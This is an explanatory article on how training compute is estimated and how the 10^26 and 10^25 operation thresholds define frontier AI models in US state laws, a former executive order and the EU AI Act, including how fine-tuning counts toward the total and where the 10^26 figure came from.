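# Defining frontier AI models by training compute: the 10^26 operation threshold and how fine-tuning counts toward it

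## What training compute is and how it is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several governments place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, called the compute threshold. These duties include testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26, which is ten times as high.

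These laws deal with general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model is a network of many layers containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer then multiplies and adds numbers layer by layer to predict the next token. The parameters start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. Training is the long process of adjusting the parameters until the predictions become good.

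Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. In this stage the model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data, and so acquires general knowledge and a command of language. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller or more specialised set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, people or software score the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, observed that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run. Some laws also count the later stages.

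Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that a developer can apply in advance and that somebody else can check. Tests of a model's abilities fail the first condition because nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute meets both conditions. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and has good reason to, since a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without learning how the model works. Evasion is also discouraged, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold, and changes nothing else, gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler compared the threshold with a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online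 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The number of users is easy to establish and directs regulators' attention, though it does not measure harm. They wanted compute thresholds to serve in the same way as a first filter before closer evaluation, and they conceded that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. A floating-point operation is usually abbreviated as FLOP. Heim and Koessler count integer operations the same way, because training methods could shift toward them.

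Counts under this definition can still differ by a factor of two, because AI chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some measuring software records the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a widely used database of AI models, counts the pair as two. Chip makers do the same when they state the speed of their products, so counting two keeps operation counts consistent with stated chip speeds.

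Training compute is the total number of operations that all the chips have performed by the end of a training run. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Writing "FLOPs" for both causes much confusion. Heim and Koessler give the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. It would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26.

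A threshold on total operations applies regardless of how quickly a model is trained. A small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month.

### What scaling laws describe

Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's training compute and its performance, measured as loss. Loss measures the error in the model's predictions, preferably on text that was not in its training data. As training compute rises, loss falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a roughly similar proportion. Developers use the extra compute for more parameters and more training data, and scaling laws also describe the best ratio between the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reproduces a plot of 231 language models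 in which larger training runs reach lower losses. The study shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper.

Legislators care about what a model can do, but the relationship between loss and abilities is less regular. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts a model's average over many tasks fairly well but its result on any single task poorly, and that fine-tuning can improve a particular ability with very little compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Scaling laws summarize past training runs, and future runs may not fit them.

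### The parameter method

There are two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One works from the design of the model and the quantity of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first runs the model forward to predict the next token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes roughly 2 operations per parameter. The computer then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this backward pass takes about twice as many operations. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how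 it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

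6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The result is almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of 10^26. A model of the same size would cross 10^26 after training on about 41 trillion tokens.

The multiplier is a rule of thumb. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 and uses 6 as a baseline. The multiplier varies partly because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention requires more computation as passages get longer, and the simple formula leaves this computation out. The omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and passages of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it. Erben and colleagues compare the simple figure of 3.8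 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. They add that training mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens would require a more detailed formula.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly restrict the formula to large models, but their test for "large" seems to contain an error. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. Any language model passes this test, because an input of 120,000 tokens would require more than 10,000 parameters and even small models have hundreds of millions. In the research literature, the condition applies to the width of the model's layers, which is a far smaller number, so a model can fail it.

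The multiplier also depends on the kind of work. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses both figures, 6 for training and 2 for generation, to total the compute for experiments that include reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and then learns from them. If a developer freezes some of the parameters during fine-tuning, those parameters take about 4 operations per token instead of 6, according to Erben and colleagues. Convolutional image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so their parameter count is a poor guide to the number of operations they perform.

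### The hardware method

The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips in the cluster, and because some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

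Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take about 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had 100,000 H100s in one place by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

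The method also gives a rough check on the Llama figure. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as normal for the largest models of the time.

The number of chips, their peak speed and the training time are easy to establish, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the compute for a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, it gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI, in an older guide, suggests assuming 30% for large language models when the true rate is unknown, which would give about 4 × 10^23 for the same run. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the results differ by more than the 30% error that the Commission allows in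 developers' own estimates. Developers don't have to guess, since they can measure utilisation during the run.

Utilisation also varies between the stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a comparatively small language model, gives hardware figures for each stage. Pretraining took about 235,000 hours on A100 chips at 21% of peak speed, and a later stage with longer passages ran at 14%. Fine-tuning and the other final stages took only 4,000 hours and stayed well below 10%, because the model generates text one token at a time, the batches are small, and the chips often stop to synchronise. The total was 5.7 × 10^22 operations, of which the final stages made up 3.6 × 10^20, well under 1%. Applying the pretraining rate to the final 4,000 hours would have overstated the compute used in them by a factor of about 2.6. That error is trivial for this model, but it would matter for one that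 used a large part of its training compute on reinforcement learning.

### Where the methods disagree

#### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models have a different design, the mixture of experts: the network contains many parallel blocks, and for each token it activates only a few. The parameters in use for a given token are the active parameters, and they are the ones that belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

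6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is eighteen times too high. It would place the model far above the European threshold, when its actual training compute is a third of that threshold. The hardware method avoids this mistake because an inactive block uses no computing time.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a developer of language models, raised the harder case of systems that combine separately trained models and send each request to whichever suits it. Adding up their training compute may exaggerate the risk of any one model, while counting each alone may understate the risk of the whole system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of measuring rules from an association of leading AI developers, bases the count on whether the models were trained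 together. If a developer trains the combination further as a unit, it is one model and all the operations count. If the parts have never been trained together, each has its own total.

#### Recomputed steps

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. In the extreme case, the computer repeats the entire forward pass, which raises the number of operations actually performed from 6 per parameter per token to 8. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, this would raise the total from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 5.1 × 10^25.

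The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation from the count. The Forum reasons that the repeated steps save memory but add nothing to the model's abilities. The parameter method excludes these steps automatically. With the hardware method, whether they count depends on how the developer defines utilisation. A log of everything the chips did will include them. Model FLOP utilisation, the more common measure, excludes them because it compares the number of tokens the cluster processes per second with the maximum possible given the model's design and the chips' peak speed.

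To calculate the maximum number of tokens per second in that definition, an engineer must know how many operations each token requires, and that figure normally comes from the parameter method. A hardware estimate that relies on model FLOP utilisation therefore partly repeats the parameter estimate, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The literature on thresholds tends to overlook this.

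#### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster, and each halving typically doubles the speed of the same chip. For many years developers trained large models mostly in 16-bit formats, but some, including DeepSeek, have since moved part of the work to 8 bits.

The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that precision has little effect on performance. They say a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. Under this rule, developers reach a threshold sooner when they train at lower precision. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in a little over 14 days if it switched entirely to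 8-bit arithmetic and kept its 40% utilisation.

Precision affects the hardware method but not the parameter method. It determines which peak speed to take from the data sheet, and using the wrong one doubles or halves the estimate. The choice is harder because real runs mix formats. For chips that handle several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. Another possible mistake is to use the higher speed that some data sheets list, which applies only when the chip can skip numbers equal to zero.

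The principle of counting all operations equally is harder to apply at very low numerical precision. BitNet, an experimental design, reduces each parameter to about one bit and eliminates most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier for such a model could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy that the arithmetic consumes, and equal counting rules out adjusting for energy. If one-bit training became common, a regulator would have to decide whether the threshold counts operations or the work they require.

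### How large the errors are

Erben and colleagues give the most detailed account of what can go wrong with each method. (The JRC commissioned the study, but the conclusions are their own and do not bind the Commission.) The parameter method can assign every operation to a particular stage or technique, which helps when a law counts some activities and exempts others. But each stage needs its own correct formula. Outsiders can seldom check the result because it depends on the model's design and the size of the training set, which developers guard as trade secrets.

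The hardware method applies to any training technique, even one for which nobody has worked out a formula. However, current tools cannot separate the computation used by activities that share a chip, such as training one model while running another. The method also doesn't cover computation on somebody else's machines, for example when a developer pays for access to another company's model to produce training data. Record-keeping is also a burden, since some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues would let developers report averages instead of a log for every chip.

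A comparison of 23 pairs of estimates found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable spread. Earlier work found a difference of at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. This is close enough for a model far from a threshold but not for one near it, since a run that comes to 8 × 10^25 operations by one method could come to 1.1 × 10^26 by the other.

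Experts disagree about which figure to use when the two methods give different results. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model, though in their annex they propose reporting both figures and taking the harmonic mean, an average that leans toward the lower value. In the example above, the harmonic mean would be about 9.3 × 10^25, just under 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI consider the parameter method more precise where the details are available. Their argument is stronger for a developer who knows its own model, because the numbers of active parameters and tokens are exact and a longer formula can remove the remaining error, which comes mostly from attention. An outside inspector will usually find it easier to count chips and days.

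The accepted margins of error also vary. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%. The European Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 operations under that rule may actually have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

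When a developer publishes little, outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less precise than those made with access to the developer's records. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence. The true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best grade, a factor of 10 for the middle grade, and a factor of about 31 for the lowest. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the lowest grade because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Without such reports, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and it warns researchers to exclude those entries from studies of how compute relates to test scores.

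## How laws word the definition

The same training run can bring heavy duties under one law and none under another, because each law attaches its own conditions to the compute threshold. Nearly all the American definitions take their central phrase from a 2023 executive order. Later definitions add a minimum cost, sort developers by revenue, or exclude models that are not general-purpose. The European Union set a lower threshold and lets a developer argue that its model should not count.

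### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model largely by its abilities. A model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that blocked the dangerous uses.

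Much of that is hard to establish before a model exists. The order required the Secretary to work out technical conditions for reporting and set interim thresholds to use until then. Reporting was required for any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A company above either threshold had to report its training plans, its security measures, who held the finished parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It did not need permission to train or release the model.

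The order set a separate test for computing clusters, based on speed instead of total operations. It covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the earlier worked example, with 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, exactly meets that threshold. Its owner would have had to report its location and computing power even if the cluster had never been used to train a model. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so on a literal reading 50,000 of the same chips would have been enough at their 8-bit speed.

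President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight.

### California's two bills

The California Legislature adopted the 10^26 figure in August 2024, when it passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A lower threshold applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model.

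The bill required much more than reporting. Before training started, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

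The replacement was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports. It has four definitions, each of which depends on the one before:

- A foundation model has a broad set of training data, a design meant for general output, and the capacity to adapt to a wide range of tasks.
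- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

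Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

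SB 53 places its more demanding duties on large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state summaries of risks from using their models inside the company. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or its requirement for outside audits.

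### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had settled on SB 53. As first passed, the act resembled SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. It prohibited a "large developer" from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

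Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they take effect on January 1, 2027. The new text copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test, and drops the ban on dangerous releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

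New York is stricter than California in some respects. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the state listing its owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

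The Illinois General Assembly followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act repeats the 10^26 definition and the $500 million test. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and begin annual audits.

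Legislators have also copied a drafting error. The filing rules in New York and Illinois both penalize a person who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but neither act defines that term. The legislators presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Read literally, the phrase suggests a further size test for models above 10^26 operations, and there is no such test.

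### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

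The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright.

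| Law | Status | Compute threshold | General-purpose models only? | Cost or revenue test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequences | No, under the interim figures | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | No | Computing cost above $100 million | State agency, with a board's approval |
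| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced March 2026 | 10^26 | No | Computing cost above $100 million | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | Legislature |
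| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | Yes | None | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |

### Fixed triggers and presumptions

The three state laws set a fixed trigger of 10^26 operations. A general-purpose model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations meets it and one that took 9 × 10^25 does not, even if the developer proves that the first is harmless or a regulator proves that the second is dangerous.

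With a fixed threshold, whether a model is covered can depend on how its training operations are counted. The state laws don't define "operation", allow a margin of error, or specify whether to use the parameter method or the hardware method, although the two can give different answers for a run near the threshold. Executive Order 14110 did define a floating-point operation, as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and the EU AI Act uses the same words. An assignment stores a value, which neither of the usual methods counts, so both texts, read literally, would produce a higher total than any developer reports. In practice, the Commission's guidelines accept the usual formulas, so this discrepancy is mainly a reason not to read the definitions too literally.

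The European threshold is a presumption, and the Commission can depart from it in either direction. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as presenting systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model that reaches at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

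The European arrangement can correct for a model that is unusually safe or unusually capable for its training compute. But it depends on a regulator with the staff to judge such cases, and a developer below the threshold can't rule out being covered. Under the state laws, a developer that knows its total compute can tell whether it is covered.

### Models and developers

All these laws place duties on a person or company, but most of the duties apply only to particular models. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and five below it is a frontier developer, but it must publish a transparency report only for the model above the threshold. Its framework need not mention the other five. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

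The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, while the rest of the act refers to frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models and still be protected. The act does not protect safety employees at companies with no model above 10^26 operations, even if the danger is identical. Illinois copied the protections but kept the narrower definition based on frontier models, and New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

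Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, host or build products on other developers' models are not frontier developers. It is less clear whether a company that further trains another developer's model is one, because that depends on how the law counts the original developer's compute.

California and New York include a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer when the run begins. In California, its safety staff gain their protections then, although the transparency report is not due until release. Illinois omits the words about intent and covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which probably means the same thing but leaves more room for dispute if the developer stops early.

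### Cost and revenue

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act defined the models they covered by training cost as well as compute. A model that passed 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million fell outside the definition, however capable it was. The compute needed to meet both tests therefore depends on the price of computing. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour, so 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and meets both tests. At $1, it costs about $69 million, and the developer could continue to about 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the cost reached $100 million.

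As chips deliver more operations per dollar, it takes more compute to meet a cost test, even if the law doesn't change. SB 1047 would have strengthened this effect by adjusting its $100 million cost threshold for inflation. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold but not the dollar amount, so lowering the compute threshold would not have extended the law to models that cost less to train.

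New York's original text had a second spending test, under which a "large developer" had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. This test could exclude only developers whose frontier models were all made by distillation, because any other model had to pass the same $100 million mark to count as a frontier model.

The revenue test in the current state laws divides frontier developers into "large" ones, which have the full set of duties, and the rest, which have only the basic ones. It does not determine which models are covered. Falling chip prices do not affect the test, and a developer can tell from its accounts which group it is in. But revenue is only loosely connected to risk. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a very large model and still not be "large". The test also uses revenue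 from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales first exceed $500 million in 2027 does not become large until January 2028. The revenue need not come from AI, so a laboratory controlled by a supermarket chain would count the chain's sales.

In all three states, the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation in California. A smaller frontier developer breaks the law if it publishes no transparency report, but these provisions set no fine for that violation.

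### Whether the model must be general-purpose

The interim figures in Executive Order 14110 applied to "any model" with enough training compute. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered any artificial intelligence model that met their tests. The current state laws apply only to foundation models. A system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only to forecast the weather would have been a covered model under SB 1047 if it cost enough, but it is not a frontier model under SB 53 because it was not designed for general output.

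Few people would worry about a weather model, but biological models are a harder case. The executive order set a special threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences such as proteins and DNA. None of the state laws has an equivalent threshold, and these models would often fail the test of generality as well. The only federal duty that ever singled them out by training compute ended with the order.

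The EU AI Act's definition also requires generality. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is indicative, not conclusive. For example, a model above 10^23 that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The figure happens to match the executive order's biological threshold, but in the Act it helps determine which models face the lighter duties.

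### Who can change the figure

The legislators and officials who wrote these definitions expected the 10^26 or 10^25 threshold to go out of date and provided for it in different ways.

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace the interim figures and then update them regularly. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models. It had not finalized the rule when the order ended, so the interim figure stayed in effect until then.

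SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds. A new nine-member board would have had to approve them. The agency would have had to consider how much compute was used to train models already identified as likely to cause critical harm.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the Legislature removed that power. The Department of Technology must instead review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow a definition in federal law or regulation where that suits the act's purposes.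 It must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria tend to favour training compute over tests of ability.

The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department invited comments through its page on the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and considered only those that arrived before June 1, 2026. The state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing as of August 2026. An ordinary California bill to carry out a recommendation, if passed in 2027, would take effect in January 2028, and one that takes effect sooner would need a two-thirds vote.

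New York and Illinois require even less, and neither mandates a specific review of the compute threshold. Starting in 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the law. Illinois has a similar requirement starting in 2029. New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations under the act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. But the 10^26 threshold is in the statute itself, and an agency ordinarily cannot change a statutory definition by regulation.

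The European Commission has more power over its threshold than any other body now in charge of one. It can amend Article 51 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that changes specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law. The Act directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. So far, the Commission has not changed the 10^25 figure.

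### A rich company and a poor laboratory

Suppose that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The company is not a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, even if independent tests show the model to be the most capable in the world. The states' revenue test does not apply, because it only determines which frontier developers are large. SB 1047 would not have covered the model either. Executive Order 14110 would have required no report on the model, though it would have required one on the company's cluster if that was fast enough. In the EU, the model is at six times the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk.

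A laboratory with $20 million in revenue and wealthy backers would need about 104 million chip-hours to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, on the assumptions used above. SB 1047 would have covered the model at any market price above roughly 96 cents per chip-hour. A discount from a cloud company would not have exempted it, because the bill valued computing at average prices.

Under SB 53 the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the short transparency report, disclose critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect its employees' right to report dangers. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise any risk assessment, and the Attorney General cannot fine it under the act. Illinois and New York treat it in much the same way, except that New York's RAISE Act does not apply if the laboratory belongs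 to an accredited university in the state and the work is academic research. The EU requires the same risk assessments of it as of the richer company, despite its low revenue.

If the rich company then bought the laboratory, their combined revenue would far exceed $500 million. The state laws combine the preceding year's revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so the laboratory would probably become a large frontier developer on the day of the sale, though the statutes do not directly address the timing.

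## Why the figure is 10^26

The 10^26 figure entered American regulation in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110. The Biden administration does not appear to have published an explanation of how it arrived at the number. The public record on the choice consists mainly of a research paper that used the number as an example, an unnamed official's remark at a briefing, and a letter in which the sponsor of California's SB 1047 defended the figure. Most other explanations were worked out backward from the number.

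### The figure before the executive order

In 2023, several researchers proposed that governments use training compute to decide which models to watch. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists a July article by Gillian Hadfield and colleagues calling for a national registry of large models, and an October paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

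The most likely published source for the number is *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. It was published in July 2023 and revised in November, after the order. In an appendix on legal definitions, the November version suggests that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", might have dangerous abilities. The paper prefaces its options with "we do not have a definite recommendation". It also suggests that models below "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could be exempt from the rules altogether, so that small and academic developers would not have to wonder whether they were covered.

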